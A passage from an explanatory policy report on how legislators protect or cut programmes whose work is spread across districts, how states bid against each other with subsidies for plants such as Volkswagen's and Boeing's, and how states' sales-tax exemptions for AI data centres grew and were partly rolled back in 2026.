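The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214. Only two Republicans voted against it and none was absent, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the March letter voted for it. Two more Republican no votes would have defeated it. In the Senate, where the vice president had to break a tie, Tillis voted no but the other three signers voted yes. Any one of them could have stopped the bill by voting no.

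Party loyalty was only part of the reason they supported the bill. It also extended tax cuts that were about to expire, so a member who voted against it to save a solar credit would have had to explain a tax increase to households across the district. A separate vote on the credits might well have gone differently.

The letters and lobbying probably softened the law. The House's first version gave wind and solar developers only 60 days after enactment to begin construction. The final law gave them a year, after Murkowski and the two Republican senators from Iowa, which has a lot of wind power, pressed for more time. The Senate also dropped a new tax on wind and solar projects.

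The pattern in the table fits local interests fairly well. Battery factories, which employ people for years, kept more of their support than solar farms, which need few workers once they are running. But Republicans had other reasons to make the same choices. Many disliked wind power and electric cars and liked nuclear power, regardless of where the jobs were. Ending the credit for electric cars also meant fewer customers for battery makers, a loss that their own credit could not replace.

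### When does spreading the work seem to protect a programme?

These histories suggest five conditions under which spreading work widely is more likely to help protect a programme. They are hypotheses, not rules, drawn from a few dramatic cases. The table includes some cases from outside this group because studying only programmes that were cut cannot reveal what saved the others.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit | Evidence |
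|---|---|---|---|
| The programme needs regular votes | Clean-energy credits: no yearly vote, largely cut | F-22, second engine, Collider: yearly votes, ended | Very weak, one example |
| The jobs are lasting and visible | Battery credits kept; Apollo cut as production finished | F-22: established production jobs, ended | Suggestive |
| No substitute offers the same districts work | SLS upper stage; the F-22 in part | Second engine and Collider: no replacement work, ended | Weak, two examples |
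| The executive is not firmly opposed | F-22, clean-energy credits | Abrams tank: opposed, survived; Collider: supported, ended | Mixed |
| Party loyalty does not override local interest | Clean-energy credits | None here | Very weak, one example |

Political insurance can work only if legislators have a decision to make, and a yearly vote gives supporters repeated chances to bargain for a programme. But the form of the vote seems to matter more than its frequency. The F-22 and the Superconducting Super Collider did best in committees and negotiations, where a few members with strong interests could add money. Both then lost, as did the F-35's second engine, when opponents forced a separate vote of a whole chamber. Most members of a chamber have little or no work at stake and can please voters by saving money.

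A large package can protect a programme from that kind of vote if the package's drafters want the programme. In 2025 Cruz used a reconciliation bill to fund SLS, and the same bill cut the clean-energy credits. A member who opposed either measure could stop it only by rejecting the whole bill. Control over what goes into the package may therefore protect a programme more than a long list of suppliers does.

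**Lasting, visible jobs.** Apollo and the battery credits fit this condition for different reasons. Apollo's suppliers had finished their work by the time NASA cancelled the last landings, while the battery factories had years of production ahead. The F-22 fits less clearly. Its jobs were visible enough in California and Connecticut to win liberal votes, but most of the 44 states had too few for a senator to notice. What matters may be the number of jobs in each district, which falls as the work is spread more widely.

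A cut programme can be replaced by new work for the same people or by another product that does the same job. Boeing had the prospect of building more core stages when it lost the SLS upper stage, and the F-35 provided some work for F-22 contractors. The Ohio engine workers were offered no replacement work, but the Pentagon already had Pratt & Whitney's engine. In all three cases, a majority could cut the programme without giving up the capability, or at least believed it could. This explains more of the results than whether the same districts received new work, but it does not explain why the Collider was cut, since it had no substitute.

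Opposition from the Pentagon often fails to end a weapons programme that Congress wants. Gates told a Chicago audience that many of his predecessors had failed, and he called his own attempt "a triumph of hope over experience". In the F-22 debate, senators recalled that Congress had saved the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, when defence secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it. The executive was divided in that case, however, because the Marine Corps wanted the aircraft. *Politics and Procurement* (Davis, 2014) gives a stronger example, in which Congress made the Army buy Abrams tanks it had not requested.

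The F-22 was unusual because the president, the defence secretary and the heads of the Air Force all publicly supported stopping production, and the president was willing to veto the defence bill over it. Congress can much more easily ignore an agency that would rather spend its money on something else.

**Party loyalty.** Only the clean-energy credits test this condition directly. The votes on the F-22, the engine and the Collider split both parties, so members could follow local interests, or their views on spending, without defying their leaders. Republicans defied the White House over SLS in 2025, but they risked little because they could do so through a bill that the president wanted. The clean-energy signers would have had to defeat that same bill to save the credits.

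A shortage of money may be another reason these programmes were cut. The spending cap of 1993, the new House of 2011 and the search for savings in 2025 all made legislators choose between programmes, as the Vietnam War had during Apollo. Handberg expects local interests to matter most when money is short, and the difference between the space station and the Collider supports him. But the F-22 already had its suppliers in place in 2009, and they were not enough to save it once senators could see that the money for seven aircraft came out of soldiers' pay.

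## How states bid against each other for plants

States compete for a plant by offering the company tax breaks, land and training, and the company chooses among the offers. When a national government spreads a programme's work, by contrast, it gives districts jobs and hopes for votes in return. A fighter's backers want suppliers in many districts, whereas a company building a car plant needs only one site. A national government can also weigh a job gained in Tennessee against one lost in Alabama, but Tennessee's governor has little reason to consider Alabama's loss.

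Bidding for plants overlaps with the spreading of federal contracts when a state subsidises a company that holds or wants such a contract. State taxpayers then help pay for a national programme in the hope of getting more of its work.

### From 400 cities to one

Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, describe how Volkswagen chose a site for an American car plant in 2008. The company cut a list of 400 metropolitan areas to 12, in seven states, and its team of 25 consultants asked those places for proposals. The two finalists were Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Huntsville, Alabama, which were less than two hours' drive apart and had the same state corporate tax rate.

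Alabama offered at least $386 million, but Tennessee won with $558 million for a plant that would employ 2,000 people, or about $279,000 per job. Tax relief made up $400 million of the package, half from the state over 20 years and half from local governments over 30. The rest paid for land ($81 million), roads and rail ($46.5 million) and training ($30 million).

A company taking bids from states tells each one about the other offers but has good reason to hide which site it prefers, because a state that knows it is the favourite can offer less. Some companies don't name a rival site. A 2022 draft of economist Cailin Slattery's *Bidding for Firms* found cases in which the company instead threatened to close a plant or not expand it.

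### When bidding moves money and when it moves the plant

Slattery treats the contest as an auction with rising bids. Each state raises its offer until the offer equals what the plant is worth to the state in wages, taxes and business for other firms. The company adds each offer to the profit it expects to make in that state and compares the totals.

Suppose a plant is worth $100 million to state A and $80 million to state B, and the company would earn $10 million more in A. State B will bid up to $80 million. State A can match that offer with $70 million, because the company's extra profit makes up the difference. State A wins the plant and keeps $30 million of the benefit. The company would have chosen A without any subsidies, so the bidding only moves $70 million from A's taxpayers to the company.

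Now suppose the plant is worth $60 million to State A and $100 million to State B, perhaps because B has more unemployed workers. The company would still earn $10 million more in A. State A will offer at most $60 million, which is worth $70 million to the company with the extra profit, so State B wins by paying just over $70 million.

| | Plant's location | A's gain | B's gain | Company's gain | Total |
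|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, no subsidies | A | $100m | 0 | $10m | $110m |
| First example, bidding | A | $30m | 0 | $80m | $110m |
| Second example, no subsidies | A | $60m | 0 | $10m | $70m |
| Second example, bidding | B | 0 | $30m | $70m | $100m |

The table measures the company's gain against building in B with no subsidy. In the second example, bidding moves the plant to a better location, because the plant is worth $40 million more to B than to A and the company gives up only $10 million in profit by moving. The combined total for the company and both states rises by $30 million, but the company gains $60 million, so the two states together are $30 million worse off than if neither had bid.

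Secrecy can raise the price further. If the company in the first example convinces A that it prefers B by $10 million, A will think it has to offer $90 million. A will still pay, since the plant is worth $100 million to it, and the bluff earns the company an extra $20 million.

These examples assume that each state knows what the plant is worth to it. If B's governor is wrong in the second example and the plant is worth only $50 million to B, the state loses $20 million and the total falls from $70 million to $50 million. Governors also have their own reasons to bid high. Slattery and Zidar found that state incentive spending per resident rose by more than 20 per cent in half of the election years when the governor was running again, compared with a fifth of other cases.

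### California's credits for a bomber

In 2014 two teams were competing for a $55 billion Air Force contract to build a new stealth bomber. One was Northrop Grumman, which had built the B-2 at Palmdale, near Los Angeles. The other was Boeing, with Lockheed Martin as its main subcontractor, and Lockheed also had a plant near Palmdale.

Lockheed asked California for a tax credit to make Boeing's bid more attractive to the Pentagon (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Governor Jerry Brown backed the idea. The bill offered $420 million over 15 years to a subcontractor that built at least 35 per cent of the aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers weigh tax credit for bomber program*, 2014). The credit was worth 17.5 per cent of qualifying wages, with a yearly limit of between $25 million and $31 million for all claims together (California Legislature, 2014).

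Northrop was bidding to be the prime contractor, so it could not claim a credit for subcontractors. It complained that it could not offer a low enough price without a similar break, according to the Associated Press' *California Lawmakers OK Stealth Bomber Tax Break*. Legislators passed the bill anyway, and Brown signed it on 10 July. The bill also contained terms to help California win a $5 billion Tesla battery plant. Five states were competing for the plant, according to the Associated Press' *Brown Signs Tax Bill That Will Benefit Tesla Plant* (2014). Tesla chose Nevada that September.

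On 15 August Brown signed a second law that extended the bomber credit to Northrop. The San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Antelope Valley Tax Credit Bill Advances* reports that this bill also let local governments refund property taxes to large manufacturers for 15 years. Northrop had said it would create 1,500 jobs in Palmdale under the contract even without the state credit, according to *Governor Extends Tax Credit To Northrop Grumman*. This is consistent with its earlier complaint, because a credit for Lockheed alone could reduce Northrop's chance of winning without changing where Northrop would build the aircraft if it won.

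In October 2015 the Air Force chose Northrop, which now builds the bomber, the B-21, at Palmdale.

The first credit could have influenced the contest, though it might have helped the team that planned to do less work in California. The second gave both teams the same advantage. The Tax Foundation's *California Offers $420 Million in Tax Incentives to Military Aerospace Contractors* (2014) pointed out that both already had major operations in the state. If each would have used Palmdale anyway, California offered up to $420 million without changing the winner or the location. The best defence of the credits is that both companies also had plants in other states and might have moved some of the work there.

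Part of the benefit may have gone to taxpayers outside California. If Northrop lowered its price by the full $420 million, the federal government saved that amount, and Californians, about an eighth of the American population, would get back only around $50 million of it as federal taxpayers. If Northrop did not lower its price, the credit added to its profit. In either case, $420 million is less than 1 per cent of $55 billion, so it would have made the bomber only slightly easier to defend in Congress.

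Slattery's draft describes the $420 million as a subsidy that Lockheed received, but Lockheed could earn the credit only by working on the bomber, and its team lost the contract. Totals based on announced deals can therefore include money that states never pay.

### Washington and the 777X

Boeing's 777X is an airliner, so Congress does not vote on whether to buy it. In 2013 Boeing had not decided where to build it. The obvious place was Everett, Washington, where workers already assembled the 777. But Boeing had put a second assembly line for the 787 in South Carolina a few years earlier, so its threat to build the 777X elsewhere was believable.

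In November 2013 Washington's legislature extended the expiry of its aerospace tax breaks from 2024 to 2040, provided Boeing built the 777X in the state. State officials estimated the extension would cost $8.7 billion, and many commentators called it the largest state tax subsidy in American history. The breaks covered the state's whole aerospace industry, but Boeing was by far the largest beneficiary.

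Two days after Washington's governor signed the state's offer into law, members of the Machinists union rejected a contract that would have ended their traditional pensions. Boeing then invited bids from elsewhere and received proposals from 22 states. Missouri's legislature approved incentives worth up to $1.7 billion. In a second vote in January 2014, the union accepted a slightly improved contract by 51 per cent to 49, which in effect made the workers' pension concessions part of Washington's bid. Boeing chose Everett.

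The case looks like the first example, in which the plant stays where the company would probably have put it anyway and the bidding only determines how much the state pays. But nobody outside Boeing knows how strongly it preferred Everett, and losing the plant would have hurt the state badly.

The law required Boeing to keep final assembly and wing production for the 777X in Washington, but it set no minimum number of jobs. Boeing's workforce in the state fell from more than 80,000 at the end of 2013 to about 66,000 at the end of 2017. Some legislators tried and failed to tie the tax breaks to employment. The job losses show that a state can get the plant it paid for and still lose thousands of the company's other jobs. They don't prove that the package failed, since Boeing might have cut even more jobs if it had built the 777X elsewhere.

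The European Union, home of Boeing's rival Airbus, challenged the package at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules forbid subsidies that require a company to use domestic goods instead of imports. Under Washington's law, Boeing would lose a reduced business tax rate on the 777X if it moved wing assembly out of the state. A WTO panel ruled in 2016 that this condition broke the rule, but the appeals body reversed the decision in 2017. It reasoned that a condition on where Boeing made its wings did not necessarily require the company to use domestic wings instead of imported ones.

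Europe did better in an older case. In 2019 the WTO's appeals body found that Washington State's reduced tax rate had caused Airbus to lose sales. Boeing then asked the state to end the rate, and the legislature did so in March 2020, although other parts of the package remained. The WTO still authorised European tariffs on nearly $4 billion of American goods a year. Europe imposed them that November and suspended them a few months later, in 2021. One state's subsidy had helped to prolong the dispute, and the tariffs affected exporters with no connection to Boeing, including makers of tractors and spirits.

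### How often does the money change the decision?

*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviews 34 estimates from 30 studies and concludes that typical incentives probably change between 2 and 25 per cent of the company decisions they are meant to influence, so at least three quarters of the companies would have made a similar decision without the money. Bartik adds that many of the studies are biased towards overestimating the effect.

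The percentage of companies' decisions that incentives change matters because a state usually pays all the companies, including those that would have come anyway. If a state pays a hypothetical $20,000 per job and changes a quarter of the decisions, each job that would not have come otherwise costs it $80,000, compared with $1 million if it changes only 2 per cent.

Larger incentives change more decisions. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, Bartik, Anderson and colleagues (2026) examined 50 large clean-energy projects and estimated a 78 per cent chance that the typical one would have gone elsewhere without its incentives. The median cost was about $385,000 per job, according to Bartik's slides of the same title (2026).

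The Upjohn Institute's *New study* (2026) forecasts that state residents' income will rise by more than the incentives cost for 35 of the 50 projects. The median forecast gain is $1.47 for each dollar spent. Electric-vehicle and battery projects return $2.34 per dollar, compared with $0.83 for the others, mainly because they promised more jobs for the money. The institute's follow-up article, *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off* (2026), reports that benefits tend to fall below costs once a state pays more than about $100,000 for each year of each job.

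These results come from a model and depend on companies keeping their promises. The Mackinac Center's *How Does MEDC Chief's Defense of Business Subsidies Hold Up*, by a Michigan think tank opposed to such subsidies, looked at eight deals in the state that promised 20,595 jobs. Companies cancelled four of them, and the think tank expects at most 4,900 jobs from the rest. The clean-energy study does account for each project's status in late 2025, but its sponsor, RMI, is a non-profit that promotes clean energy. More importantly, the study counts only the winning state's residents. By that measure, State A's $70 million in the first example is a success, although the two states together got nothing for it.

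The first example also shows why it is hard to say whether an incentive "worked". A's $70 million was decisive, because A would have lost the plant if it alone had refused to bid. But if neither state had bid, A would have got the plant without paying anything. Bartik's percentages apply to one place withdrawing its offer, while Slattery estimates what would happen if all states stopped bidding at the same time.

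In that case, about half of the companies in her data would choose a different state. Her sample is 387 large deals between 2002 and 2017 in which states competed, so it isn't surprising that subsidies mattered more than in Bartik's typical case. In the published version of *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery (2025) finds that competition raises the combined gains of companies and states by less than 5 per cent, and that the companies get all the benefit. According to a summary in Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Bidding for Firms*, states paid more than $40 billion to put plants in places that valued them about $13 billion more. Most of the deals therefore involved a large transfer from states to companies.

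Even this small gain may be overestimated. Slattery assumes that states judge a plant's value correctly, so competition cannot make the combined result worse in her model. When she includes a cautious estimate of what companies spend on site consultants, the gain falls from 4.3 to 1.2 per cent.

### What the winners get

Slattery and Zidar studied 543 deals from the same period, worth a total of $82 billion. The average company received about $160 million and promised 1,500 jobs. The cost per job ranged from $11,500 in the cheapest tenth of deals to $858,000 in the most expensive. Aerospace was one of the most expensive industries, averaging $586 million across 31 deals. A few very large packages raise that average. In Slattery's smaller sample, the average aerospace deal was worth $389 million, but the median was $108 million.

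Companies choose places that are already doing well, so comparing places with and without new plants would be misleading. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) instead compares counties that won a large factory with those that came second or third, using finalists published in the property magazine *Site Selection*. The runners-up had survived the same long selection process, and productivity at their existing factories had been following a similar trend.

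The study covers 47 plants that opened between the early 1980s and early 1990s. Five years after an opening, existing factories in the winning county produced 12 per cent more from the same labour, machinery and materials than those in the losing counties. The effect was larger for factories that used similar workers and technology to the new plant, though in some counties productivity fell. Wages also rose, so profits grew by less than productivity.

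Those gains give a state a legitimate reason to subsidize a plant. But Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues later found that large plants also raise productivity hundreds of miles away, at factories whose owners also have factories near the new plant. The winning state therefore pays the whole subsidy but gets only part of the productivity gain.

Slattery and Zidar used a similar comparison for more recent deals and found much smaller benefits. Employment in the plant's own industry rose by about 1,500 jobs in the winning county relative to the runner-up, close to what the average company promised. They found no strong evidence of job growth in the rest of the local economy. Tennessee officials had predicted that the Volkswagen plant in Chattanooga would create 14,000 jobs, including indirect ones. Vehicle manufacturing there gained about 2,750 jobs, but any effect on total employment was hard to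 detect.

The findings probably differ because the researchers chose their cases differently. Greenstone and colleagues studied large factories, while Slattery and Zidar studied large subsidies, which also go to headquarters, warehouses and offices. When Slattery and Zidar applied their method to the older sample of factories, they too found wider benefits. A large subsidy is therefore poor evidence that a plant will help its neighbours.

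Poorer counties pay more per job, as the second example would predict. Counties with average wages below $40,000 paid over $350,000 per job, compared with less than $100,000 in counties with average wages above $100,000. But the poorest counties seldom reach a company's shortlist, so bidding does little to help the places where a new job may be worth the most.

### Attempts to limit the bidding

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. American accounting rules now require local governments to report the revenue they lose to tax incentives, but Slattery and Zidar cite a finding that about half of municipalities had reported no such losses. Some may have had nothing to report, and the rules leave governments a lot of discretion. Michigan, Kansas and Montana also require evaluations of their business tax incentives. Publishing a deal helps voters judge it, but other companies can also learn from it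 what to ask for, and the magazine *Site Selection* runs a feature on the incentive deal of the month.

Repayment clauses, often called clawbacks, let a government recover money if a company breaks its promises. Paying only after the jobs exist is safer still. In 2017 Wisconsin and its local governments offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn almost $5 billion for a factory, including about $2.85 billion in state tax credits that depended on hiring and investment. Foxconn built far less than it had promised, and in 2021 the state cut the credits to at most $80 million. But governments had already spent heavily on roads, land and utilities, which are hard to reclaim. Bartik and colleagues still favour training and infrastructure, which they estimate are 50 per cent more effective per dollar than cash. Repayment clauses enforce only what is in the contract, so one in Washington's law would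 not have protected Boeing's other jobs unless the state had first made the company promise to keep them.

States could also agree to stop bidding. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri promised not to offer tax incentives to companies that moved across the state border within Kansas City, though both rushed to complete large deals just before the agreement took effect. The agreement was unusually easy to reach because a company that moves a few miles can keep most of its workers and customers, so the region gains almost nothing from the subsidy.

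A national truce would be much harder to reach. In the second example, A would get the plant and gain $60 million, while B would lose its $30 million and have no reason to sign. Slattery estimates that many states in the South and Midwest would likewise lose most of the plants they had won with subsidies, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep theirs or gain more. New York legislators have proposed a ban and urged other states to join. A and B could both gain if A paid B to accept the truce, but states have no established way to make such payments.

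The European Union limits how its member governments can bid against each other. Its law forbids them to give companies aid that distorts competition, unless the aid fits an exemption or the European Commission approves it. In general, only disadvantaged regions can offer a large company subsidies to locate there, and the EU also sends development money to poorer areas. The Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid, even if the government doesn't want it back. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in tax from Apple. Ireland and Apple both fought the order, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024.

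These rules cannot stop governments outside Europe from bidding. After the Inflation Reduction Act offered large American subsidies for batteries, the Commission let member states match foreign offers in some cases. In January 2024 it approved €902 million in German aid for a factory planned by Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that might otherwise have built the plant in the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025, before the German factory had made any batteries.

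## State tax breaks for AI data centres

States also bid for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run, usually by exempting their equipment from state sales tax. Unlike Tennessee, which knew roughly what its package for Volkswagen would cost, a state offering this exemption often does not know the cost in advance, because any company that meets the legal conditions can usually claim it, and the total depends on how much equipment those companies buy.

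### How the exemption works

To qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption, a company signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency, usually promising to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. It then pays no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or backup generators until the exemption expires in 2035, according to Walczak's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*. Texas requires at least $200 million and 20 jobs, and its exemptions last 10 to 20 years. Ohio negotiates each exemption separately. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* reports that Amazon's 2014 agreement there could last until 2055.

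Most states set the conditions for their tax breaks when data centres were smaller, so nearly every new one now qualifies. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for the watchdog group Good Jobs First, found no state that limited how much tax one company could save or how much revenue the state could lose in a year.

The cost of these tax breaks rises with each generation of servers, because sales tax is a percentage of the price and AI chips are more expensive than ordinary processors. Companies also replace servers every two to five years, while factory machinery can last for decades. In Washington State, exempting replacements seems to cost more revenue than exempting first purchases. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the governor's office expected $60 million a year from taxing replacement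 servers and a little over $25 million from ending the exemption for new data centres.

Suppose a company installs $10 billion of equipment in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax, replaces all of it every five years at the same price, and employs 200 people permanently. The state forgoes $600 million in tax on the first purchase, or $3 million per job. Over 20 years the company buys the equipment four times, so the state forgoes $2.4 billion, or $12 million per job, which is $600,000 per job per year. If each generation of equipment costs 20 per cent more than the last, the 20-year total rises to about $3.2 billion, or $16 million per job.

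Virginia's actual tax saving per job is lower than in the example because operators there bought less equipment per worker. They reported saving $1.94 billion in tax in fiscal 2025 and employing 9,395 people, or about $207,000 per job for that year, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is still about twice the $100,000 per job per year at which benefits tended to fall below costs in the Upjohn Institute's study of clean-energy projects.

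The cost per job excludes construction workers and the electricians and plumbers who regularly service the buildings but work for other firms. It also leaves out the other taxes a data centre pays, which can be large. And it assumes the company would have bought the same equipment in the same state even without the tax break. If the company would have gone elsewhere, the state has not lost the $600 million.

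Leaving out higher electricity prices makes the exemption look better than it is. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech study which found that when a data centre opened, local employment rose by about 3.5 per cent but electricity prices rose by about 5 per cent. Residents pay the higher prices whether or not they get any of the jobs.

### Estimates that were too low by a factor of ten

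In February 2023 the Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, estimated that the state's data centre tax exemption would cost $130 million in fiscal 2025. Two years later, the estimate for that year had risen to $1 billion. The state expects to forgo at least $1.3 billion in 2026 and $3.2 billion over the following two years, according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. Ohio had forecast a cost of about $127 million for 2025, but its exemption cost $1.6 billion, or $2 billion with local taxes, according to Schiller (2026), in *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks*, and Walczak.

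| State | Early official figure | Later figure | Source for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100m a year, projected | $1.6bn in fiscal 2025; $1.9bn with local tax | Bloomberg Tax; Virginia Department of Taxation |
| Texas | $130m projected for fiscal 2025 | $1.0bn for fiscal 2025; at least $1.3bn in 2026 | LeRoy and Tarczynska; Cobler and Mahajan |
| Georgia | $10m spent in 2020 | $2.5bn in 2026, with local tax | Robinson |
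| Ohio | $127m projected for 2025 | $1.6bn in 2025; $2bn with local tax | Walczak; Schiller |
| Illinois | $10m spent in 2020 | $371m in 2023, with local tax | LeRoy and Tarczynska |

The early figures for Georgia and Illinois are actual costs, so they show how fast the exemptions grew, not how inaccurate officials' forecasts were. Georgia's latest estimate, from February 2026, is also uncertain, because Bloomberg Tax had given a figure a quarter as large, $625 million, at the start of the year. Local taxes may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it, since they made up less than half of Georgia's 2025 total.

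Virginia has three official figures for the value of its data centre tax breaks in fiscal 2024. The state's financial report gives $733 million, which counts only state tax. The legislature's audit commission gives $1 billion, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*. The companies reported $1.29 billion, including local tax. Over the ten years to fiscal 2024, the commission counts $2.7 billion, or 53 per cent of what Virginia spent on economic incentives. Some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. The commission's estimate for fiscal 2022 rose from $81 million to $411 million when it changed its method.

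States don't always check whether companies meet the conditions of their tax breaks. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified, and found six of the 20 out of compliance. The rate of non-compliance may be lower among the other centres if auditors began with those they suspected.

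### Why the counts run from 32 to 40 states

LeRoy and Tarczynska counted 32 states with tax programmes for data centres in April 2025. A year later, Good Jobs First's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals* counted at least 36 that exempt equipment purchases from tax. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 38 states with any tax incentive specifically for data centres. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, counts 40 in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), but it includes property tax breaks and cheap electricity rates.

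Walczak also counts 38 states, but on a different basis. He includes the five states with no general sales tax, which have nothing to exempt. He leaves out Alabama and Nevada, whose exemptions are partial, and Arizona and Ohio, which have paused theirs. Removing the first five and adding the other four gives 37 of the 45 states that have a sales tax. This is probably the best count of states that offered a sales tax break at the start of 2026.

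Fourteen states, including Indiana, North Carolina and Louisiana, do not publish the cost of their data centre tax breaks, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), which summarizes the later Good Jobs First report. The true number is arguably higher, because Illinois stopped publishing a yearly cost after 2023 but is not on the list. Some states have no law requiring companies to report what they save. Indiana had so few companies claiming the exemption that a published total might have revealed one firm's taxes.

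### The retreat of 2026

By CBPP's count, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict these tax breaks, and eight states passed one. Most of the measures that took effect are narrower than they sound. Plautz and Tomich (2026), in *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*, had already counted bills in 28 states by the end of April. The counts probably differ because the two sources define a restriction differently.

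| State | What happened in 2026 | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Law ending tax breaks for data centres that open from 1 August | Tax breaks for centres already open |
| Washington | Law ending the exemption for replacement servers | Exemption for new centres' equipment |
| Arizona | Three-year pause on applications from 1 July | Exemptions already approved |
| Illinois | Governor's pause on new agreements from 1 July | Existing agreements |
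| Ohio | Governor's pause on new applications from late May | Existing agreements, including for new buildings |
| Virginia | Two-year tax on data centres' electricity | The whole sales tax exemption |
| Pennsylvania | Each chamber passed a repeal separately | The exemption, since neither repeal had become law by July |

CBPP calls Maine the only state to repeal all its data-centre subsidies. Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, gives an August date for the repeal, which means it applies only to new centres. Maine is not among the 20 states with the most data centres, so it probably gave up less than Virginia or Texas would by doing the same.

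Virginia came closest to a large repeal. Its Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger and her fellow Democrats in the House objected that this would break the state's promise to companies that had already invested, and the legislature adjourned without passing a budget. After a four-month dispute, both chambers accepted a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour of electricity that data centres use. The Senate passed the budget 23–16 and the House 71–22, according to Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget, consumption tax for data centers included* (2026). Spanberger signed it on 30 June.

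The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), as enacted, taxes data centres' electricity use from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million. The state can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund any excess in proportion to what each company paid. That cap is less than a third of what the companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. Once about 62 100-megawatt centres are running, further growth brings the state no more money from this tax but can still increase the cost of the exemption, which has no cap.

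Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the exemption for future agreements, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. On 27 May 2026 he told the state's Tax Credit Authority to stop considering applications after that month's meeting while a legislative committee studied the industry. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) points out that the pause creates uncertainty for projects without approval. Schiller, who works for an Ohio group that wants repeal, objects that Amazon, Google and Meta already have agreements and can use them for buildings they have not yet started. The pause may therefore favour the largest companies over newcomers.

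In April, Washington's legislature restricted the tax exemption for replacement servers, but tax summaries disagree about which data centres are affected. Walczak writes that existing centres can no longer claim the exemption, while Leddy mentions only urban centres. In December, Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the remaining exemption for new centres as part of his 2027–29 budget. The legislature has not yet voted on the proposal.

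Texas could matter more than any of these. Governor Greg Abbott has promised to work with legislators to repeal the state's exemption, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026 and next meets in January 2027.

### Is an exemption a subsidy?

Good Jobs First argues that states should cancel the exemptions because they mostly enrich some of the world's most valuable companies. Its director, Greg LeRoy, says no form of state spending is "more out of control". Because companies qualify almost automatically, legislators never vote on the yearly total as they would on a school budget.

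Writing for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak argues that taxing the equipment, rather than exempting it, would be the distortion. A sales tax is supposed to fall on what consumers buy. If a state also taxes the machines used to make those goods, businesses pass some of that tax on in their prices, and consumers pay sales tax on a price that already includes tax, which economists call pyramiding. A grocery chain uses data centres to track its stock and process payments, so a tax on servers would make food slightly more expensive even in states that exempt food from sales tax.

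Walczak adds that 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt factory machinery without requiring any minimum investment or number of jobs. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year in tax on manufacturers' purchases, far more than on data centres, with little opposition. A sales tax on servers would also be unusually heavy because data centres replace them often. In a Tax Foundation model that Walczak cites, a $1 billion data centre earning $33 million a year would owe $58 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that.

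*Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that generally available exemptions for business purchases are not subsidies. But most data-centre exemptions are not generally available. Texas excludes buildings under 100,000 square feet and buildings shared by several companies, so a small firm may pay tax on a server that Google could buy tax-free. Walczak agrees that this is bad design and wants states to exempt all data centres automatically.

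The argument about business inputs is persuasive as a principle of taxation, and it makes "subsidy" a misleading word for an exemption that every business gets. It is less helpful to a state deciding what to do with $1.6 billion, because Ohio could follow the principle and still have to raise another tax or cut a service. Walczak replies that faster growth in data centres has not cost Ohio any revenue, but this is true only of centres that would have gone elsewhere if Ohio had taxed them.

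### The county gains more than the state

Data centres provide almost 45 per cent of the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, and occupy about 3 per cent of its land. Most of this revenue is property tax, and the buildings create little need for schools or other services. The state has no comparable source of revenue from them because it relies mainly on the income and sales taxes that workers pay, and data centres have few workers.

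Virginia's tax department estimates that companies using the exemption in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years. It subtracts the $3.2 billion of sales tax forgone and reports a net gain of $2.1 billion. This treats the exemption like a cash grant, even though Virginia would have collected no sales tax on any servers that, without the exemption, companies would have installed in another state.

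A better test is how much of the investment depended on the exemption. Virginia collects an amount A in taxes and forgoes an amount B in sales tax. Without the exemption, it would collect A + B if all the investment still came, and proportionally less if only some did. The exemption therefore breaks even when the share of investment that depended on it equals B/(A + B). The table assumes that the state bears 74 per cent of the forgone tax, as it did in fiscal 2023.

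| | Taxes collected (A) | Sales tax forgone (B) | Share of investment that must depend on the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $1.7bn | $2.4bn | 58% |
| Local and regional | $3.6bn | $0.9bn | 19% |
| Together | $5.3bn | $3.2bn | 38% |

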